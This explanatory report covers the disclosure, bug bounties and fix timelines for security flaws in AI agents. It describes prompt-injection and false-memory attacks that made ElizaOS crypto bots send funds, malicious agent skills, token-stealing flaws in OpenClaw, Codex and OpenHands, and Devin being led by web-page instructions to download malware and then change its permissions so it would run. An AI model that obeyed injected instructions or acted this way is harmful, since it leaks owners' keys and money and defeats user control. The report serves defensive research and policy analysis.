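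The researchers connected an ElizaOS bot to an X account and gave it a wallet on a testnet, a practice network whose coins are worthless. They replied to the bot on X, asking it to send 0.001 ether to their address, and it did. They then repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, where the bot transferred real funds. Nobody lost anything because the bot and wallet were part of the researchers' own test set-up.

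This attack was easy to stop. When the researchers marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, the bot refused the request. They then found a way around that defence through the bot's memory.

ElizaOS stores its conversations with every user on every service and later adds parts of that history to the model's input. On Discord, a chat service, the researchers sent the bot a message with an invented conversation and a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only the question but saved the whole message. When a user later asked the bot on X to transfer funds, it sent them to the attacker's address. In a second version, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the memory database, which a real attacker would have to break into first. They demonstrated both versions only on testnets.

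In the study, a bot paid out real money when a stranger simply asked for it, and paid out practice money because of a false memory. Nobody tested the bots that held the $25 million, so we don't know how much of it an attacker could have taken. Some owners may have set spending limits or kept strangers from talking to their bots.

Patlan and colleagues compared the attacks on a larger scale by building a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks and trying more than 500 attacks on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The comparison favours the memory attacks because the researchers planted the false memories themselves, so 55.1% is the success rate for an attacker who has already managed to plant them. All four models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide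 to agents on sale now.

Extra training helped much more than warnings in the prompt. It cut the success rate of 121 memory attacks on a small open model from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used only one-step tasks, and d'Oleire Uquillas cautions in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* that the defence may not hold up in more complex situations.

A list of approved addresses, or a confirmation message to the owner's phone, would block many of these transfers whichever model the agent used. But an approved list is awkward for people who often pay new addresses, and Patlan and colleagues call manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. SlowMist disagrees. It considers giving an agent full control of assets high-risk, and recommends having the agent prepare transactions for a person or a separate wallet to sign. As a compromise, Bitget suggests giving the agent its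 own sub-account containing only what it needs. SlowMist's advice seems right for savings, but Bitget's limit may be enough for a small trading account whose owner can bear to lose all of it.

### Alerts, audits and bounties

Cryptocurrency firms often warn the public immediately instead of observing an embargo. This makes sense for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds. A thief can empty a faulty contract in a single transaction, and users who hear about the fault in time can take their money out. But if no fix is ready, the warning can also attract more thieves to the contract.

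A quick alert does less harm when the danger is malicious software, because the criminals who made it already know what it does. OpenClaw users can download skills for their agents from a marketplace called ClawHub, and criminals have uploaded some that steal passwords. In February 2026, SlowMist's founder used X to publicize a count of 1,184 malicious skills, according to Crypto News Navigator (2026). Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills to ClawHub, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. People who installed a malicious skill before it was deleted still need a warning.

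SlowMist has also researched skills itself. Cryptopolitan's *ClawHub hosts AI agent skills enabling supply chain attacks* (2026) says SlowMist built on work by another firm, Koi Security, which had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. SlowMist compared more than 400 skills and found that many connected to the same few internet domains or to a single address, which suggested an organized group. Investigators who trace stolen cryptocurrency similarly link wallets by the transfers between them.

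Much of the sector's work happens under audit contracts, in which a project pays a firm to examine its code, often before launch. An audit can get a flaw fixed before anyone's money is at risk, but it can also leave the public with very little information. SlowMist's report describes its audit case about the wallet transfer in one sentence, without giving the product, version or date, so other people using the same product can't tell that the case concerns them.

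Cryptocurrency projects often base bug bounties on the money at risk. On Immunefi, a large bounty platform for these projects, many programmes offer about a tenth of the funds that a flaw endangers, up to a maximum. Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, paid one finder $10 million in 2022. Such sums give finders a reason to report a flaw instead of stealing the money.

The formula is hard to apply to agents. A tenth of the $25 million in ElizaOS bots would be $2.5 million, but that money belongs to many separate owners, and the developers of the free framework don't hold it. The amount at risk from one prompt injection also depends on how much each owner has put in their agent's wallet, which the person who finds the flaw may not know.

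Some firms work on both blockchains and agents. Trail of Bits' published disclosures include *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), about getting agents to run an attacker's code, as well as a flaw related to Ethereum and another in a method for creating cryptographic keys jointly. All of this work examines what happens when software trusts a stranger's input. A firm with that expertise has reason to examine agents, including those without cryptocurrency wallets.

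CertiK, another blockchain auditor, reviewed more than 280 advisories and 100 CVE identifiers from before 18 March in its *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026). Most of the report organizes flaws that others had already disclosed, but CertiK draws some useful conclusions from them. For example, it considers careless installation at least as dangerous as faulty code, and advises non-technical users to wait for a safer version.

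CertiK also tested ClawHub's screening of skills. After the first malicious skills came to light, ClawHub had begun checking skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to HackerNoon (2026), CertiK made a test skill, installed it without much difficulty while VirusTotal's verdict was still pending, and then used it to run commands on the machine through Telegram. Another skill, which VirusTotal had rated suspicious, did trigger a request for confirmation. O'Reilly had already shown in January that people would install an unvetted skill, and CertiK's test showed that the new check could come too late to prevent this.

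### Public losses and nervous traders

Cryptocurrency researchers have evidence that most software researchers lack, because transactions are recorded on a public ledger. Patlan and colleagues link to the record of their bot's payment on the main Ethereum network, so anyone can confirm that it took place. After a real theft, investigators can see how much money left a wallet and often follow it from there. Copying someone's private messages, by contrast, may leave no public trace.

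However, the ledger doesn't show why an agent made a payment. An agent signs with the same key whether or not it has been tricked, so the transfer looks like any other. To attribute a payment to prompt injection, investigators need the agent's logs, which the owner may have deleted or may not want to share. An owner who made a bad trade could also falsely blame the agent. The theft of API keys and chat logs, the subject of SlowMist's alert, doesn't appear on the ledger at all.

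Firms and news sites in this sector also have products to sell and readers who trade on what they read. Bitget promotes its own agent and skills site in its joint report with SlowMist on the dangers of trading agents. The exchange MEXC republished PANews' *SlowMist* (2026), a brief item on the Clawdbot alert, beside an offer of rewards for trading a token. Crypto News Navigator, a site that collects cryptocurrency news, labelled Cryptopolitan's article on malicious skills "Bearish", a trader's word for news likely to lower prices.

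Clawdbot had no token, but on the day of SlowMist's alert people were trading one that carried its name. While Steinberger was renaming the project, scammers took over its old account names and used them to promote a fake token called CLAWD. Rekt reports that the token's market value passed $16 million within hours, then fell below $800,000 after Steinberger denied any involvement. There is no sign that SlowMist's alert affected the price. If a project does have a token, a public warning before the flaw is fixed could cause a sell-off, and anyone who knew of the flaw before the warning could profit by selling first.

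## What do bug bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

A cryptocurrency project can set a reward based on how much money a flaw puts at risk, but the flaw in Ana's umbrella example put none at risk. Companies that make general-purpose agents instead publish lists of the flaws they will pay for, usually with a range of rewards. Whether Ben's hidden sentence is on the list depends on which company's assistant Ana was using.

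### Four vendors' rules

OpenAI runs two programmes. The older one pays for conventional security flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March, covers abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, rewards go up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them. An unwanted umbrella reminder does little harm, so Ben would have to show that the same trick could do something worse.

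Google has had a separate programme for AI flaws since October 2025. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. It is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search, Gemini or Google Calendar. Attacks that steal sensitive data from the same products earn up to $15,000, according to SecurityWeek.

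heise's *Google* explains that Google's list includes prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. This contradicts Infosecurity Magazine's report that prompt injections are out of scope. Ana couldn't see the white text, and it changed her calendar, so Ben's finding comes closest to qualifying here. Google excludes jailbreaks and other complaints about what a model writes. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to send those through the product's feedback button, which records details such as the model version.

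Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of the Copilot assistant, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code earns $30,000 for a good report and $10,000 for a poor one. "Inference manipulation", a category specific to AI, earns at most $8,000. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for a type of flaw it is already trying to fix more broadly. The bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant, ran for a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event.

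Anthropic's programme on the bounty platform HackerOne covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes the behaviour of its models. Several rules in the version of 7 May 2026 reduce what a finder can expect to be paid. If a report leads only to a new warning in the documentation, Anthropic may pay $100, the sum Aonan Guan received for one of his findings. Flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that can start a coding agent whenever someone proposes a change to a project, count as "non-core" unless the finder shows that they affect something more important. New features, which have had the least outside testing, also count as non-core for their first month in preview.

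Another rule concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of this prompt, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. It is reasonable not to pay many people for the same underlying mistake, but finders can't see the unfinished fix, so they can't tell before starting work whether a new bypass will earn anything.

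Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

### A hijack that works four times in ten

Suppose Ben builds a more serious demonstration. He puts a hidden sentence on his own test page that makes his assistant send the contents of a test calendar to a stranger's address. It works in four of ten tries, which is below OpenAI's 50% threshold.

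An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Ben's attack, *p* is about 0.4, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if each works 40% of the time | The same if each works 5% of the time |
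|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. Ben's sentence might always work on assistants with one setting and never on others. If so, trying it again on Ana's assistant would give the same result. An attacker could still succeed by putting the sentence on a popular web page, because many different assistants would read it. If a thousand did, and the sentence worked on only 5% of them, about fifty people would lose their calendars.

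The threshold makes more sense given that the staff who triage reports have to see the attack work. If an attack succeeds half the time, they have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five tries. If it succeeds 5% of the time, they need 59 tries for a 95% chance, and even if every try fails, the report could still be correct.

Ten trials are also too few to apply the rule fairly. An attack that works half the time will succeed four times or fewer in 38% of such tests. One that works 40% of the time will succeed five times or more in 37% of them. A finder less honest than Ben could therefore repeat the test until the attack succeeded five times, and report only that batch. It takes about a hundred trials to tell the two attacks apart with much confidence.

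*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high, because a flaw that works only once can still do substantial damage. The post also quotes more detailed rules under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the finder shows the result was not a fluke. Four successes in ten are clearly not a fluke, so Ben might be paid after all. But someone who had read only OpenAI's announcement would probably not send the report.

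The vendor would do better to ask every finder how many trials they ran and how many succeeded, and then judge the flaw by both its success rate and its harm. A 5% chance of losing a whole mailbox is worse than a 90% chance of getting an unwanted reminder to bring an umbrella. This would take more work, but the vendor could limit it by asking for complete logs and running long tests only when the possible harm was serious.

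### What 264 companies accept

Most makers of AI products have much less detailed rules than these four, and many have none. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the 264 companies they studied. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, describes the method most fully. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid those that merely put "AI" in their advertising. They looked for each company's policy on bounty platforms, on its website and through search engines, and sorted the 168 policies they found by what each one covered. To check their method, two of the researchers separately classified the same 100 passages about AI, and they agreed closely.

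Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as "proactive" because they explained how to report at least some AI problems. Another 115 were "silent", with a policy that didn't mention AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive": seven expressly refused AI reports, and the researchers could find no reporting channel for the other 96. Companies with silent policies may still fix AI flaws. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention them, yet Cursor had repaired one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code.

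Companies mostly accept AI flaws that resemble familiar ones. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data included it. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them, while one accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and six excluded them. The 71% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues give for prompt injection is based on 14 companies, too few to generalise to the industry.

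Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix fully. The first reason is a good one when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but it is much weaker when someone gets instructions for making a weapon, because the danger is to other people.

Companies that paid for AI flaws generally paid at least as much as they did for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes with public information on AI rewards, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The researchers tracked policy changes up to August 2025, before Google launched its AI programme and OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. Some companies that had no published rules on AI flaws then may have them now.

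### What finders earn

Vendors advertise their maximum rewards, but the averages are far lower. Fortune (2023) reported the first payments from OpenAI's security programme, and Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, gives averages for both OpenAI programmes a few days after the second opened. Google (2026) publishes totals for its invitation-only hacking events, and dividing these by the number of reports gives a rough average.

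| Programme or event | Reports | Average per report | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI security, at its launch in April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 | Fortune |
| OpenAI security, three months to spring 2026 | not given | $590.95 | Quinn |
| OpenAI safety, first days | 2 | $500 | Quinn |
| OpenAI safety, later in 2026 | 6 since launch | $250 over three months | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
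| Google AI event, April 2025 | over 70 | about $5,700 | Google |
| Google cloud event, June 2025 | 130 | about $12,300 | Google |

The $250 average is also the minimum that OpenAI's safety programme pays. The forum post describes six awards as very few for a programme dating from July 2025, but OpenAI announced the programme only in March 2026, so the awards came in a much shorter time. The post gives the most likely explanation for the small number as OpenAI's agents being hard to hijack. That may be right, but it may also be that few people took part or that OpenAI rejected many reports. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects.

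Google's averages are higher partly because it invites proven researchers to these events. By October 2025, Google had paid a total of a little over $430,000 for AI flaws, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. The April event alone paid more than $400,000. If the total includes that event's payments, people who sent in AI reports outside the events had earned very little from Google by then. The total later rose to $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. That was only about 5% of what Google paid for flaws of all kinds that year.

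Finders also have costs. According to the bounty hunter Luke Stephens, whose views are summarised in tl;dr sec's *#336*, top hunters spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on the best AI models. Someone who spends $1,000 a month would need two average payments from OpenAI's security programme, or four from its safety programme, to cover that bill. Testing also takes time. If Ben ran a hundred five-minute trials to establish his success rate, he would spend more than eight hours on them. A $250 reward would pay him about $30 an hour for those trials, and nothing for finding the flaw or for his other reports that the vendor turned down.

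Bounties at this level suit people who earn a salary elsewhere or can find many flaws quickly with automated tools. They are a poor way to fund a month's work on one difficult agent.

### Prizes for jailbreaks and hijacks

Vendors pay for jailbreaks, but mostly in private. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply or be invited. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for similar work, and according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* it also required a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify when the finding is a way to get weapons advice, but it also means the public may never learn whether anyone won.

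The public learns more from open competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

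That is a success rate of about 3%, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A low success rate is therefore little reassurance when attackers can keep trying. The 3% also counts every failed draft, so an attack may have been quite reliable once a contestant found the right wording.

The contest's prizes come to less than three dollars for each successful attack. No vendor could buy individual reports at that price, and the figure is that low only because most contestants work for little or nothing. The organisers get attacks on many models under the same conditions, so they can compare vendors in a way that a bounty run by one company can't. But the contest used simulated tools in situations the organisers chose, so a flaw in how a real product stores its passwords would not have come up.

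### The flood of AI-written reports

Bounties rely on the assumption that writing a convincing report takes some effort, and language models have removed much of that effort. The first well-known bounty to end as a result was for curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Since 2019 the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had been real, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were.

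When 15% of reports describe a real flaw, the maintainers read about seven reports to find one, and at 5% they read twenty. If each report takes half an hour to check, the time needed to find a real flaw rises from a little over three hours to ten. In a small project, the same few people also have to write the fixes.

Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. It briefly moved its security reports to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne without offering money. By April, Stenberg was saying that good reports, most of them made with AI, had largely replaced the bad ones, and that there were so many that dealing with them took hours a day. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were sending in guesses for money, but AI models also got much better at finding bugs in those months, so it's impossible to tell from curl's experience which mattered more.

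Google's experience suggests that better models have not eliminated bad reports where bounties are still on offer. In March 2026 it complained about AI-generated reports of imaginary or trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The pause doesn't apply to Google's programme for AI products.

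Other programmes have changed too. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports, and Google reduced some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, although it expected to pay out more in total, according to SecurityWeek. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google quadrupled the basic reward for some Chrome flaws involving memory errors. Kovacs (2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*) links the increase to a new focus on complex cases. In November, Google offered $250,000 for flaws in the design of its cloud that give an attacker full control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Google is evidently still willing to pay outsiders, but increasingly for finding flaws that low-cost automated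 searches miss.

People in the trade disagree about what this means for bounties. Stephens denies that they are finished, but accepts that many more people can now find serious bugs and that payouts have fallen because demand has not kept up. He worries more that the price of the best models could shut out talented people. Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, argues that reports have become a commodity and that the valuable work is now checking and repairing. This conclusion suits his employer, Xint, which sells security software, but it also fits what happened at curl, where good reports were nearly as much of a burden as bad ones.

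AI use alone is a poor reason to reject a report. tl;dr sec describes a system built by Andy Gill in which AI agents search for bugs and Gill discards any result he can't reproduce on a clean machine with a working demonstration. The system found two vulnerabilities in the standard library of Go, a programming language maintained by Google. Go is among the projects covered by the bounty that Google paused, so the pause also closes that route to finders who check their results. Anthropic has a better rule, which lets the company close theoretical reports from scanners or AI and requires finders to confirm each flaw themselves and supply a working demonstration.

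Reports of agent flaws are harder to check than reports of ordinary software bugs. A maintainer can check a report that a certain file crashes a program by opening the file. But if a certain email is reported to hijack an assistant, and the assistant ignores it five times, the report may be false or the attack may work one time in twenty. A model can also write a hundred such emails in a few minutes, each with a plausible explanation. This is probably the best argument for a reliability threshold, though the threshold also excludes some real dangers.

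Bounty platforms are also starting to use AI for triage. That could shorten the wait for good researchers, who now get slow answers because of bad reports, according to tl;dr sec's *#343*. But some finders distrust the platforms. Joel Margolis, a bounty hunter since 2017, objected when HackerOne advertised an automated testing product as trained on customers' earlier bounty findings. The company's founders withdrew the claim after researchers complained. Finders who suspect a platform will use their reports to build a product that competes with them have one more reason to publish elsewhere.

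### What safe harbour can and can't protect

Ben might decide the money isn't worth it and still want to know whether he could be sued. Under its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith. Anthropic itself decides whether a researcher has followed the policy, and it withdraws the protection from anyone who makes threats or demands payment for silence. Researchers also may not attack other people's accounts or keep any data they find.

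Many companies don't promise safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause the difference, since companies that have thought about AI reports tend to have more complete policies in general.

A vendor can give up its own legal claims against Ben, but not anybody else's. This limit matters for agents because they connect to other companies' services. OpenAI, for example, requires anyone testing the risks of MCP connections to obey the terms of the third parties involved. Ben needs hardly any protection if he hides his sentence on his own test page and uses his own accounts, but if he edits the museum's real page, the assistant's vendor can't stop the museum from complaining to the police.

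A vendor also cannot prevent prosecutors from bringing charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. Because this is a policy rather than a change in the law, a later administration could withdraw it. It does not affect private lawsuits or apply in other countries.

Research on model behaviour has even weaker protection. Anthropic's legal promise covers people who look for vulnerabilities under its policy, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers from the programme. Anthropic invites people to email it about these problems but doesn't clearly extend the promise to those who do. In 2024 the US Copyright Office also declined to exempt researchers who test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour from the rules against bypassing digital locks.

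These researchers risk losing their accounts as well as being sued. Someone testing whether an assistant will help with a crime looks, in the vendor's logs, very much like someone who wants that help, so the vendor may close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that covers testing for unwanted behaviour as well as security flaws, but it protects researchers only when they test systems from companies that have adopted it.

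## How long does it take from private report to public notice?

After reporting a flaw privately, the finder has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. Among cases with known dates, the wait ranges from three days to seven months. It depends largely on the vendor, who may fix the flaw overnight or never reply. It also depends partly on the finder, who may hold back a finished report to publish it with others.

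### Two quick fixes in OpenClaw

*One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) gives the times for a test on 26 January 2026, when the security company Ethiack ran its AI testing agent, Hackian, on its own copy of OpenClaw. Hackian started at 13:21 UTC and had confirmed a flaw by 15:05. Ethiack told OpenClaw's maintainers at 18:02 and, at their request, sent them a proposed fix the next day. The fix entered OpenClaw's main code at 21:32 on 28 January, a little over two days after the report.

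The flaw, now CVE-2026-25253, was in OpenClaw's control page. A link could give the page the address of a different gateway, and the page would immediately connect to it and send the owner's authentication token. An owner who visited a malicious website could therefore lose control of the agent and the computer. The attack worked even on a machine unreachable from the internet, because the owner's browser made the connection. After the fix, the page asked the owner before connecting to a new address.

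Ethiack's account is dated 29 January and links to the full attack code. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January. The version number suggests the 29th, so the gap may only reflect time zones. Still, some owners may have had access to the details of the attack before they could install the new version in the ordinary way.

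Another security company, depthfirst, had found the same flaw with its own automated scanner. It published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) on 1 February, and the US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), has the same date. GitHub listed OpenClaw's advisory a day later, with a severity of 8.8, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). depthfirst doesn't say when it reported the flaw. Two companies found it at about the same time, which is a good reason for haste, because a criminal with similar tools could have found it too.

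Even the date of public notice can be disputed. Ethiack published its findings three days after reporting the flaw, but the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gives the first public disclosure as a SecurityWeek article of 3 February, eight days after Ethiack's report.

Oasis Security found ClawJacked, the other well-known OpenClaw flaw of that winter. *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), which the company published on 26 February, describes how a malicious website could guess the password of a gateway on the visitor's computer. The site could try hundreds of passwords a second because OpenClaw did not count failed attempts from the gateway's own machine. The attack needed a guessable password, so it did not affect owners who used a long random token.

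Oasis praises the maintainers for producing a fix in less than 24 hours, but does not say when it reported the flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the latest published version on 26 February was 2026.2.24, so owners probably had less than a day to install the repaired version, 2026.2.25, before Oasis described the attack. The flaw's CVE entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025*, dates from 19 March, three weeks after Oasis's post. A security team that relied on CVE numbers alone could have left the old version running until then.

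Both fixes were fast, but the January one was also narrow. On 1 February, depthfirst pointed out that OpenClaw accepted connections without checking which website they came from. By late February, OpenClaw checked some kinds of connection, but not the kind ClawJacked used.

### Reports that waited for months

Flaws that are fixed quickly aren't always announced quickly. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that an attacker could hide commands in a software project and use them to steal a GitHub token from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), they reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. OpenAI issued a first patch within a week and made further improvements by late January.

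The public learned of the Codex flaw on 30 March, 104 days after the private report, when SiliconANGLE published *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI could fix its own servers without its customers' help. But a customer whose token had been stolen before the first patch had no reason to replace it until the end of March.

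The company behind the coding tool Cursor took far longer to deal with a simpler bug. On Windows, Cursor would run a program with a certain file name if the program was in the folder of a project the user had opened. A stranger who got a programmer to open such a project could run code on the programmer's computer without having to fool a language model. Mindgard, a company that tests AI products, reported the bug on 15 December 2025, and its *Cursor 0day* describes what happened next.

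Mindgard waited a month for an invitation to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne because Cursor's automated system failed to send one. Mindgard asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact, and Cursor's head of security sent the invitation manually on 15 January. HackerOne closed the new report as out of scope the next day, reopened it after reproducing the bug, and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but received none. It told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and published on 14 July, 211 days after its first email.

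In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor concedes that it failed to "close the loop" with the researcher in good time, though it held that the bug was outside its bounty rules. The date of the fix is less clear. Mindgard describes the bug as unfixed, but its latest dated test is from 30 April. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer cites press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the bug was fixed on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published.

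That customer's security team had stopped its staff from using Cursor and wanted a statement from the vendor before lifting the ban. The CVE number came three days after Mindgard's post, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). Cursor confirmed the change to its code only in August, when it told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

HiddenLayer (2025), another AI security company, found that hidden instructions in a project's documentation could make Windsurf, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, send a secret key to a stranger, even when the user had switched off automatic execution. It emailed Windsurf's makers on 1 August 2025 and wrote again on 14 August. Cursor had replied once to the report it received, but Windsurf's makers had not replied by 18 September. HiddenLayer published on 17 October, 77 days after its first email.

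Windsurf's makers could be reached in those weeks. Tenable's *TRA-2025-47* (2025) records that on 5 September Tenable suggested a fix to them, which was to have Windsurf ask the user before it opens a web address. In October, Tenable sent them two reminders that it would publish on the 13th. Windsurf may have thought it was already dealing with the problem and seen no need to answer everyone who reported something similar. If so, HiddenLayer couldn't have known without at least a one-line reply.

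### Rehberger's month of disclosures

Johann Rehberger described several of Windsurf's weaknesses on his blog, Embrace the Red, before HiddenLayer published. The blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) announced a series for that August to warn people about flaws in agents and draw attention to vendors who did not respond. Rehberger also wanted the industry to check reports and fix flaws faster, because attackers were starting to use AI.

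Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. One is about research agents in general, and the last demonstrates an experimental AI virus. The other 27 cover 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, two agents from Amazon, and Windsurf, which is the subject of four posts.

Willison (2025) summarized the first fifteen posts in *The Summer of Johann* and reported that vendors had typically had 90 or 120 days to act. Some had acted in that time. Rehberger marked all three flaws in the coding agent Amp as fixed, and those in Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot had CVE numbers. Willison found the number of unfixed flaws alarming and noted that most would be hard to fix without making the product much less useful. Rehberger's later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), describes responses ranging from rapid fixes with CVE numbers to late fixes or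 none.

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, is one of the unrepaired cases. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access and found that instructions on a web page could get Devin to download and run malicious software. When the file failed to run, Devin changed its permissions and tried again. Cognition acknowledged the 6 April report within days but left questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days, according to Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, published on 6 August.

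The wait was even longer for a flaw in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes how the agent could leak a GitHub token by displaying an image from a stranger's website, with the token hidden in the image's address. Rehberger reported this on 13 March through the project's security page. After 17 days without an answer, Rehberger complained in a public ticket that the report had been ignored, without describing the flaw, and was promised that somebody would look. Rehberger then dropped the finding from a conference talk because there was still no fix. The vendor replied on 9 August, the day the post appeared.

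Ninety days from 13 March would have been 11 June. Rehberger chose to wait another 59 days, at least in part to fit the August series. The delay gave the vendor more time, but it also left users unaware of a leak that Rehberger thought the vendor could stop by refusing to load images from unknown sites.

### The intervals side by side

The table gives the dates for these seven cases. A dash means that the accounts above give no date or number.

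| Product and finder | Private report | Fix | CVE identifier | Publication | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 (Ethiack, depthfirst) | 26 Jan 2026 (Ethiack) | In the code 28 Jan, released about 30 Jan | 1 Feb 2026 | 29 Jan 2026 (Ethiack), 1 Feb (depthfirst) | 3 |
| OpenClaw, ClawJacked (Oasis Security) | — | Within 24 hours of the report | 19 Mar 2026 | 26 Feb 2026 | — |
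| Windsurf (HiddenLayer) | 1 Aug 2025 | — | — | 17 Oct 2025 | 77 |
| Codex (BeyondTrust) | 16 Dec 2025 | First patch within a week, more by late Jan | — | 30 Mar 2026 | 104 |
| Devin (Rehberger) | 6 Apr 2025 | None by publication | — | 6 Aug 2025 | 122 |
| OpenHands (Rehberger) | 13 Mar 2025 | None by publication | — | 9 Aug 2025 | 149 |
| Cursor (Mindgard) | 15 Dec 2025 | 13 Jul 2026, according to Cursor | 17 Jul 2026 | 14 Jul 2026 | 211 |

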